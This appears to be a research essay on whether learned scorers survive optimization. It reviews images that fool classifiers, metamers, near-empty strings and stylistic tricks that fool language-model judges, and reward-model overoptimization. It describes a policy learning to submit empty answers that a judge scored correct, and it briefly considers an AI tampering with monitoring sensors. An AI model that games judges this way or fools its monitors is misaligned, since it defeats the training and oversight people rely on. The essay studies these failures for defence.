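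That prediction matters when the purpose is to go beyond the examples. The researcher Ege Erdil argued that a system that only samples the actions people would take might act faster and more cheaply than people, but would repeat their mistakes and wouldn't come up with good plans that people would never think of. The defender of diffusion models answered that a planner could learn from its own simulated experience instead of human examples. This removes the limit, but it also moves the planner away from the cases where anyone has checked the scorer.

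### How wrong can a score be?

Grace's reply to Yudkowsky rests partly on the idea that small errors in a learned value function do little damage. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who wrote a long response to her essay, agreed that this holds for one kind of small error. Let *f* again be the score and *g* the target, and suppose they never differ by more than ε on any outcome. If *s* is the outcome with the highest score and *s*\* is the one that is really best, then

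$$g(s) \ge f(s)-\varepsilon \ge f(s^*)-\varepsilon \ge g(s^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The maximizer loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches.

The guarantee requires the error to be small everywhere. Jenner and Treutlein instead expect the score to be nearly perfect in situations that people understand easily and completely wrong in a few others. In their example, an AI system tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it. A reward learned from human approval could be accurate in almost every normal situation and still rate the tampering highly, because everything would look fine to the people watching. Portraits that look right in sample after sample are evidence that typical errors are small, but they provide little evidence about the largest error, which is the one in the inequality.

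Erdil also argued that if a face generator produces one grotesque image in a million, the harm is small and the developers can use the failure to improve the model. They would not have that chance with a system whose decisions can do unlimited damage.

Ronny Fernandez, in conversation with Erdil, said he thought the passages on values were the strongest part of Grace's essay. He drew a different distinction between faces and plans. People can judge a picture of a face almost flawlessly, because looking like a face is little more than looking like one to people. But a plan can look good without being good. If the task is to keep a diamond safe in a room, there are many ways to make the diamond appear to be there when it is gone.

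So the face analogy is weaker for values than it first seems, even if a model learns values as well as it learns faces. Developers can spot a bad face by looking at it and then retrain the model. The defender of diffusion models proposed doing the same for planners, with the discriminator improving alongside the generator. This is a good proposal as long as someone can correctly label the new plans, and Fernandez's examples are cases where people can't.

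One commenter defended Grace by saying she had claimed only that learned models do not drop important parts of a complicated concept, not that classifiers resist attack. That seems correct, and her claim did count against the older worry. But it leaves open Soares's question, which experiments on image classifiers had already begun to answer.

### Images that fool classifiers

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would assign to a chosen class with as much confidence as possible. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring images and alters them at random. They had hoped to get recognizable pictures.

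The first classifier identified handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.94% on ordinary test images. Within 50 generations, the search repeatedly found images that looked like static but that the classifier labelled as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

The researchers suspected that the digit classifier had seen too little data, only 60,000 images, so they tried AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. This was a small, early test of whether more data helps, and the result depended on which search they used.

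| Classifier | Kind of image searched | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | static | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

When Nguyen and colleagues searched among images of static, 45 of the 1,000 classes still had one that scored 99% or more. From that search alone, they might have concluded that the larger dataset mostly solved the problem. But a search among images with symmetry and repetition found much higher scores in a quarter of the time, and its median of 88.11% is close to what AlexNet gave natural photographs. On a website where people did the selecting, the same method of drawing had produced pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognize, so a limit in the method doesn't explain why the patterns were unrecognizable.

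The winning patterns contained features of the objects they were classified as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeated one feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. This looks like a modest real example of Yudkowsky's edge instantiation, with more buttons raising the classifier's confidence even when the picture no longer resembles a remote control.

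Nguyen and colleagues attribute the patterns to the classifier's training, which rewarded it for telling categories apart. That requires only features that one category has and the others lack. A baseball's stitching is enough to rule out the other 999 labels, so training did little to make the network learn what a whole baseball looks like. The test treated the classifier's score as a rating of how good an example of a baseball an image is, which the classifier never learned to give. That is arguably unfair, but people often make the same substitution when they use a learned score as a goal. A reward model that learned to tell better answers from worse ones among typical drafts may likewise have learned only the features that separate those drafts.

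Dogs and cats were harder to imitate than other categories. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network might have been harder to fool here because the dataset has many breeds of each, which gave it more data about such animals. Their other explanation is that a high score for one breed requires a low score for every similar breed, so the number of competing labels could matter more than the amount of data. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

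### Do other networks catch the mistake?

A second network rejects only some of the images that fool the first. Nguyen and colleagues tested pairs of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For the photograph classifiers, the second network gave about 64% of the fooling images the same label as the first, but only about 6% received at least 99% confidence from both. Agreement was lower when the designs differed. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, a more accurate network.

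The researchers then had the search maximize the average score of three networks with different designs. This made the search harder, but after 4,000 generations it had still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%. A second network offers much better protection when the search cannot also select images that fool it.

The researchers then added the fooling images to the training data as an extra category, retrained the classifiers, and searched for new fooling images. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the digit classifier's training data, but it was no harder to fool. Retraining did help the photograph classifier, whose median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

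However, part of the improvement came from recognizing the drawing method. When the researchers showed the retrained network 70 recognizable pictures that people had made with the same method, it classified 45 of them as fooling images. It had learned a useful rule for rejecting that style, which is different from learning what a baseball is. A search using another style might have got around the rule, but the researchers did not report testing one.

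### Inputs that a network treats as equivalent

AlexNet was already old when Grace wrote her essay. Maximizing a score is also only one way to look for mismatches between models and people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used metamers instead. A metamer is an input that differs physically from another but produces the same response in some system. For example, two different mixtures of light can look like the same yellow to a person.

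Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a natural image, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. The resulting image is called a metamer. Each layer in these networks depends only on the ones before it, so a close match at one layer carries through to the final output. If the network ignores the same differences that people ignore, people should be able to recognize the metamer too.

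People sorted the images into 16 categories. They could usually recognize metamers from the early layers, which stay close to the original picture, but recognition dropped at later layers and ended near chance. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise to people, yet the networks recognized the metamers as well as the originals. This pattern held in all ten vision networks in the main comparison. Five were trained on the standard ImageNet photographs and five on larger datasets, so extra data on that scale did not remove the problem.

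Networks trained without labels, rather than as classifiers, showed the same failure. Speech networks also showed it, and people could rarely match their late-layer metamers to the right word. Some changes to training and architecture made metamers easier for people to recognize, but in every network the researchers tested, late-layer metamers remained much less recognizable than natural images or sounds.

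This weakens the optimistic case more than a faulty score would. Developers might be able to fix a faulty score just by finding a better readout of what the network represents. But if a face and a patch of static produce almost identical activity at a layer, no ordinary readout from that layer can reliably tell them apart. Developers would have to use earlier layers or train the network differently.

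However, metamers are made by matching the activity that a real picture causes, not by maximizing a score. They show that some unrecognizable images score about as well as real ones, not that they score better. A search for the highest score might end at a recognizable image or an unrecognizable one. Best-of-*n* with a good generator would almost never find a metamer, because the generator would almost never produce one.

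Feather and colleagues also found that people could generally recognize a network's metamers when other networks could. They conclude that much of the mismatch between networks and people comes from quirks of individual networks. This fits the finding that many images evolved to fool one network did not fool another. It also suggests that networks that respond similarly to natural images can still respond differently to unnatural ones.

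### Classifiers whose maximized images look right

Changing how a classifier is trained can make the images that maximize its score look much more like what people have in mind. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used adversarial training, with attacks that could alter each image only within set limits. They then followed the gradient to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class, much as one of Nguyen and colleagues' methods had done, but their results were recognizable pictures of the class.

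The same procedure could also fill in missing parts of a picture, sharpen a blurry one and turn one kind of object into another. Santurkar and colleagues needed only one classifier for each dataset, trained only to classify, and they name adversarial robustness as the key ingredient. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes how altering an image to maximize a class score produces meaningful features of the class with a robust classifier, but imperceptible and meaningless changes with an ordinary one. Its method uses a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model, which helps keep the images realistic.

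Adversarial training may help by making a classifier rely on features that only a large, visible change can alter. An ordinary classifier can rely on faint patterns that people don't notice, but adversarial training penalizes this because an attacker can add or erase such patterns within the permitted limits. A search that raises the adversarially trained classifier's score therefore has to make visible changes. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image editing, cites a similar conjecture that adversarial training keeps a classifier's gradients closer to natural images. It also reports that a classifier trained against only very small alterations can still generate images while keeping high accuracy on ordinary ones.

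These results are the best evidence in the dispute over faces that a classifier can pass Soares's test, at least for some classes and some searches. But the classifiers needed a different training objective, one that already included a search for the network's mistakes, so the results don't support the idea that scale produces this robustness.

The method may be hard to carry over to concepts like helpfulness. With images, developers can alter each pixel slightly and be confident that the correct label stays the same, which gives them an unlimited supply of correctly labelled attacks. Text has no such rule, because deleting the word "not" from a medical answer can make it dangerous, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning intact. Fernandez's problem also applies to plans, because people may not know the correct label even after careful study.

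### Would a model of ordinary images help?

Nguyen and colleagues proposed another remedy. Their classifiers estimated only *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given an image. If a model also estimated *p*(*x*), the probability of the image itself, a fooling image would get a very low *p*(*x*), which could be used to lower the model's confidence in its label. They couldn't test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet work well on large, varied collections of photographs.

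Better generators later made part of the test possible. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini and colleagues (2023) turned text-to-image models into classifiers. They added noise to a picture, had the model remove it under each candidate label, and chose the label that gave the best reconstruction. These classifiers relied on shape more than texture, as people do, and their errors on distorted pictures were unusually similar to people's. This suggests that learning to generate images can produce more human-like concepts than learning only to tell categories apart. But the distorted pictures came from fixed collections, so the result doesn't show what a maximizer would find.

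There is also a reason to doubt that a generative classifier gets the protection that Nguyen and colleagues described. Its confidence in a label is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

where the sum runs over all the labels on offer. If an image is a trillion times less likely than a photograph under every label, that factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The classifier can still be almost certain that a patch of static is a starfish, because static could be slightly less improbable as a starfish than as anything else. To benefit from *p*(*x*), the system has to check it separately.

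Maximizing *p*(*x*) would not be safe either. One participant in the face dispute observed that the most probable essay under a language model is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated. Setting a minimum threshold for *p*(*x*) is more sensible and would probably reject most static. But it would also reject an unusual answer that is better than anything in the training data, so a developer who wants such answers has to loosen the threshold and rely more on the score.

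## How easily are language-model judges fooled by short strings and by style?

In tests from 2025, several language-model judges usually accepted a blank space as the solution to a maths problem. This is evidence against the idea that scale makes concepts hard to game, because language models learn from far more data than Nguyen and colleagues' image classifiers did, and developers can tell a judge in plain words what to look for.

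### From a text to a verdict

To use a language model as a judge, a developer has to turn its predictions of the next word into a grade. The prompt usually contains a question, a response and grading instructions, sometimes with a reference answer that is known to be correct, and it ends by asking for YES or NO. The model processes all of this into one list of numbers, *h*, at the final position, and from *h* it computes a score *z* for every possible next word. The verdict depends on the difference between two of these scores:

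$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}} = (w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Yes}})\cdot h + b$$

Each *w* is a fixed list of numbers that the model stores for a word, and *b* is a constant. A positive *F* means NO and a negative *F* means YES, so the verdict depends only on where *h* lies along a single direction. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found that the judge's first word determined the decision in all 2,200 prompts checked.

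The same model might solve the problem if it could write out hundreds of words of working. A one-word verdict has to come from a single pass, and nothing guarantees that the model's knowledge of the problem will affect *F*. The list *h* also encodes the response's length, tone and resemblance to the start of a good solution. Suppose a wrong solution gives *F* = 2, so that the probability of NO is 88% and that of YES is 12%. A surface feature that lowers *F* by 3 raises the probability of YES to 73%.

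### Ten near-empty responses

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered the problem when a training run went wrong. They were using reinforcement learning to improve a 7-billion-parameter model, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge had the reference answer and only needed to check whether the response matched it. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were the same stock heading with no solution under it, yet the judge marked about 90% of the model's responses correct.

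The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three stock English openings to a solution, and translations of one of those openings into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from two general collections and three mathematical ones, which cover grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), high-school problems (MATH) and olympiad-level problems (AIME). None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

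The table compares these rates with accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of real responses with human-checked labels. The last column gives the highest rate for any one of the ten responses on any one collection.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
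| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 extra examples | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Accuracy on real responses barely predicts the other two columns. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are equally good at ordinary grading, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts near-empty responses more than four times as often. Zhao and colleagues write that punctuation alone fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time, but their detailed results list 35.9% for a blank space on GSM8K and at most 24.4% for any punctuation mark. The worst case also varies by collection. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on one general collection, but accepted it for 57.7% of the MATH problems.

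### Size, reasoning and the question

Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but its agreement with people was only 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which made it useless as a judge. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, agreement rose above 0.8, but false positives also rose sharply. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models had fewer false positives and still agreed well with people. False positives rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

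The researchers suspect that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. Such a judge would wrongly answer YES because it had solved the problem correctly. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. The 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a collection of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

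Self-solving probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, judges should make the most false positives on problems they find easy. Qwen2.5-72B does have a higher false-positive rate on grade-school arithmetic than on olympiad problems, but Claude 4 Sonnet shows the opposite pattern, with a rate of 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority verdict of five attempts had mixed results. The 72-billion-parameter model's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but its rate on GSM8K rose to 95.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Llama 3 8B improved on MATH, where its rate fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. The test introduced reasoning and voting together, so it can't separate their effects.

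Fine-tuning helped much more. The researchers started from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and added 20,000 opening sentences that announce a solution without giving one, all with the label "incorrect". None of the additions matched the ten test responses. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the whole set almost never accepted a near-empty response, and it graded real ones about as well as GPT-4o. However, most of the improvement came without the additions, since the 160,000 ordinary examples alone go with a rate of 1.1%, against 12.6% for the original model. (The fine-tuned judges also used a stricter prompt, which may account for some of this.)

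Qwen2.5-72B, which labeled those 160,000 examples, itself accepted near-empty responses two-thirds of the time. The smaller model apparently learned to grade from the larger model's labels on real responses without also learning to accept near-empty ones.

### Replacing the answer or adding to it

We can't tell from ten hand-picked responses how many others would work. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for short strings that a language model might plausibly write during training, and tested them on six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When a string replaced the whole response, the false-positive rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set.

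That figure counts a question as a failure if any string in the pool fools the judge, and one pool held 936 strings. If each of those strings worked on only 1% of questions, independently of the others, 99.99% of questions would count as failures. But the individual strings were much stronger, with a median success rate of 30.3%.

The rates were much lower when Li and colleagues kept an incorrect solution and added the string after it. The mean rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialized maths judge, and 27.5% for a small Llama model. It was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for the two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judges from Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

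The two settings test different parts of the concept. When the string accompanies a wrong solution, the judge can compare the solution's answer with the reference, and the mismatch pushes *F* towards NO. The string usually fails to outweigh that push, which suggests that most of these judges do have a working concept of a matching answer. When the string is the whole response, there is no answer to compare, so the verdict depends on whatever else affects *F*. Nearly every response in ordinary grading contains an answer, so a judge could become very accurate without learning to check that one is there.

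The second setting is more informative about whether a judge can recognize a wrong answer. It is less informative about optimization, because a model in reinforcement learning writes the entire response and need not include a wrong answer. Li and colleagues warn that the rate under replacement does not estimate how often a model would produce such strings, but Zhao and colleagues' training run shows that a model can produce them.

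The judges also had different weaknesses. Removing every string that contained special symbols, formatting markers or verdict words cut Omni-Judge's rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, so a simple filter would remove most of its problem. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fooled it.

### What retraining changed

Li and colleagues fine-tuned judges on the strings they had found and tested them on strings found with other model families. The rate at which Qwen3-30B was fooled fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. Omni-Judge's rate rose from 30.4% to 32.3%, because most of its training strings were of two kinds and the test included others. That rate fell to 10.0% when the researchers gave nine kinds of string equal weight in training. The variety of training strings seemed to matter more than their number. Omni-Judge was fooled 4.0% of the time after training on ten varied strings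 and 99.9% of the time after training on fifty, most of them of two kinds, though the researchers did only one training run for each setting.

On Li and colleagues' strings, Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge, trained with 20,000 extra examples, had a false-positive rate of up to 9.6%, compared with up to 10.8% for the judge trained without them. The extra examples seem to have protected the judge mainly against responses that resembled them. Both judges still did far better than the general-purpose ones, which suggests that training a judge specifically to check answers gives some broader protection. But the strings came from searches against other models, and a search aimed at these two judges might have found strings that fooled them more often.

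Li and colleagues repeated the search against the judges they had retrained. They found no working strings in 50 attempts on Omni-Judge or in 807 on Qwen3-30B.

They then let a model look for the judge's weaknesses without giving it any strings. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B's verdict as the reward. Ten runs used the original judge and ten used the retrained one.

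| | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of false positives per run (of 8,000 responses) | 655 | 42 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| True accuracy of the trained model | 15.4% | 19.0% |

Across these runs and a similar set on GSM8K, 88% of the original judge's false positives were empty responses. The retraining focused on other kinds of strings, but false positives on empty responses still fell from 11,594 to 74. This is the best evidence in either paper that retraining can fix more than the cases it covers.

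But a good score against fixed strings did not guarantee a safe reward. A judge called General-Verifier accepted Li and colleagues' strings less than 4% of the time, yet all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. It approved unfinished solutions after hallucinating answers at the end of them. A stronger model exploited the judge less. Three runs with 7 billion parameters and the original Qwen3-30B produced between 96 and 191 false positives each.

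### The pull of style

Judges also tend to favor long, neatly formatted and confident answers. This failure is less obvious than accepting a blank space, because such answers often are better, and a model trained on human writing and preferences can be expected to associate style with quality.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, separate this kind of bias from ordinary error. They describe a verdict as a function of each response's quality (how well it does the task), attributes that should not matter, and the context of the comparison. A judge makes an error when it misjudges quality, such as by missing an arithmetic mistake. It is biased when changing the irrelevant attributes or the context shifts its verdict while quality stays the same. For example, it might prefer a wrong answer once that answer appears in bold under a heading. Their benchmark tests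 12 such biases and counts only cases that the judge got right before the change. They found substantial biases both in prompted judges and in models that output a numerical score. Training on deliberately biased examples reduced the biases without much loss of general ability.

Researchers had recognized the problem by 2024. AlpacaEval's developers added a length correction to the win rates in their benchmark, which uses a language model to compare chatbots' answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) examined the influence of style on judges, and *RM-Bench* (2024) tested whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content when style varies. The same year, Zheng and others tested a "null model" that ignores the request and always gives the same answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, nonsensical strings were enough to score highly on several benchmarks with language-model judges.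 This result belongs with the short-string failures, because a constant answer has no quality that its style could signal.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges separately for formatting bias and length bias. He built pairs of answers that should tie, such as the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullets and bold type. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the marked-up or longer answer minus the share in which it picks the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means it always picks the marked-up or longer one.

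| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik checked whether Markdown is just easier to read by asking two people, who preferred it in 57% of 30 pairs. Every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, a large gap, though the sample is tiny. The preference for length also had limits. When he cut an answer short, so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. The order of the answers, a well-known source of bias in earlier judges, hardly mattered.

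Assertive wording has a smaller effect, which depends on the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), it shifted the probability of the outcome by at most 0.02 under one prompting method and by 0.08 to 0.14 under another. Switching the language of a comparison also changed 10.7% to 14.4% of four judges' verdicts in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026).

More recent judges can still be fooled, but some do better. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle images as well as text. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made them reject it less often, by about 13 percentage points on average, and deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain ones. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once an explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text did not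 support the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when explanations were added.

Some grading tasks show little bias toward longer answers. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between an answer's length and its score was never above 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specialized models and didn't score higher for it.

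### Shallow concept or poor readout?

The judge's concept of "correct" might be little more than a set of surface features that usually go with correct answers. Or the concept might be sound but the readout poor, which would be much easier to fix.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on a part of the LLMBar benchmark in which the more appealing of two answers is deliberately the worse one. The judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict which answer people prefer. The probes agreed with people 84.6% of the time, without any change to the judges.

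Part of that success is misleading, because a probe could do well by detecting length. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time in this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So more than half of the probes' 39-point advantage over the verdict remains. That remainder might partly reflect surface features that nobody measured, but it is hard to explain if the judges' concept is entirely shallow.

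On other tasks, probing the judges' activations gave little improvement over their verdicts. On JudgeBench, which consists of difficult problems with unambiguous answers, the judges' order-averaged verdicts agreed with the labels 54.5% of the time, and the probes agreed 54.0% to 54.8% of the time. Probes also gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The activations seem to contain useful information missing from the verdicts when style misleads the judges, but not when the problem is too hard for them.

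In one of the interventions, removing the direction that carries length from the judge's activations changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but left agreement with people the same. This counts against a simple version of the poor-readout view, in which the verdict is a sound judgment plus a bonus for length. If that were right, removing the bonus should have raised agreement with people.

Finding information in the activations also doesn't show that the judge uses it, as Mukherjee and Sitaram stress. The same caution applies to *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), in which activations recorded before the verdict predicted whether each of four judges would change it when the order of the answers was swapped.

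For the short strings, the case for a poor readout is stronger. Removing the question makes some judges far more reliable without changing a single weight, and it can't have taught them what an answer is. Signal detection theory, which *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* applies to judges, offers another way to check. It separates how well a judge can tell right from wrong from how readily it says YES:

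$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(A), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(A)\right]$$

*H* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, *A* is the share of wrong or worthless ones it accepts, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A low *d*′ means the judge has trouble telling the two kinds of answer apart, while *c* shows whether its threshold is badly placed. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B accepted one short, ordinary phrase in place of an answer for 85% of the MATH questions and accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers, which gives a *d*′ of at least 2.05. If the bell-curve assumption holds, a stricter threshold would have let it judge about 85% of each kind correctly. The judge could tell them apart reasonably well, but its threshold for saying YES was far too low.

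A more direct test would be to train a probe on the judge's activations for ordinary responses and see whether it rejects the strings that fool the judge. If it did, the problem would be in how the judge turns its activations into a verdict. If a worthless string produced nearly the same activations as a correct answer, much as Feather and colleagues' metamers matched natural images in image networks, no probe at that layer could help.

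Even a probe that passed would only be a better readout on a fixed set of inputs. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes depended on labels from the kind of data they graded. Probes fitted on other judges raised agreement with people by 8 points on LLMBar, but left it unchanged or slightly lower on two other benchmarks. The researchers also used a probe's verdicts to label training data for a small model, which then agreed with held-out human labels 78.7% of the time. Agreement was 46.3% when the labels came from the judge's own verdicts and 82.5% when they came from people. But the training used a fixed pool of answers, so the small model could not write new ones that the probe would overrate.

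## What happens to reward models when a system is selected or trained against them?

A language model trained with reinforcement learning can write new answers that its reward model overrates, rather than only choosing from a fixed pool. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) describe the model being trained, called the policy, as an adversary of the reward model.

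A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's errors without any intention to deceive. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, each round of training makes the policy's answers a little longer. The training algorithm reinforces any response that scores well, whether the response was good or the reward model scored it wrongly. The small model in Li and colleagues' experiment learned to submit empty responses in this way, although nobody had shown it one.

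### How far a policy has moved

Researchers usually measure this kind of optimization by how far the policy has moved from where it started. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For each response *y*, the logarithm measures how much more likely the response has become, and the sum averages this over the new policy's responses. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is 0. If every response the new policy produces is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

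Best-of-*n* changes no weights, but the selected responses still have a different distribution from the originals. If no two responses tie, one that outscores a fraction *u* of the initial policy's responses becomes *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

whatever the language model or the reward model. For *n* = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For *n* = 60,000 it is about 10, so sixty times as many draws add only 4 nats.

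### A gold model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on overoptimization. Plotting the target against the KL divergence takes far more human ratings than anyone could easily pay for, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used its preferences to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

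As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the initial policy followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes how strongly optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. Both vary with the method and the reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

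Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the data they used to find them would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

An illustrative case with α = 1 and β = 0.2 shows the shape of the best-of-*n* curve:

| Distance, *d* | Draws needed, *n* | Gain in gold score |
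|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Someone who drew 24 million responses would do no better than someone who drew six. The proxy score would not show this, because selecting from more responses can only raise it.

Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than selection does to get the same effect, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the curves looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

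Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, and a proxy that learned this rule would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

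### More parameters and more data

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit came from the lower β. In the illustrative case, halving β to 0.1 would move the peak from *d* = 2.5 to *d* = 5 and double its height to 2.5.

This is some of the clearest evidence that scale makes a learned concept harder to game. It also suggests that the gains come slowly, because under a logarithmic trend each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same improvement. The curve still has a peak as long as β is above zero.

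More preference data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results disagreed. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

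A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy apparently did not exploit the proxy's errors any faster, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

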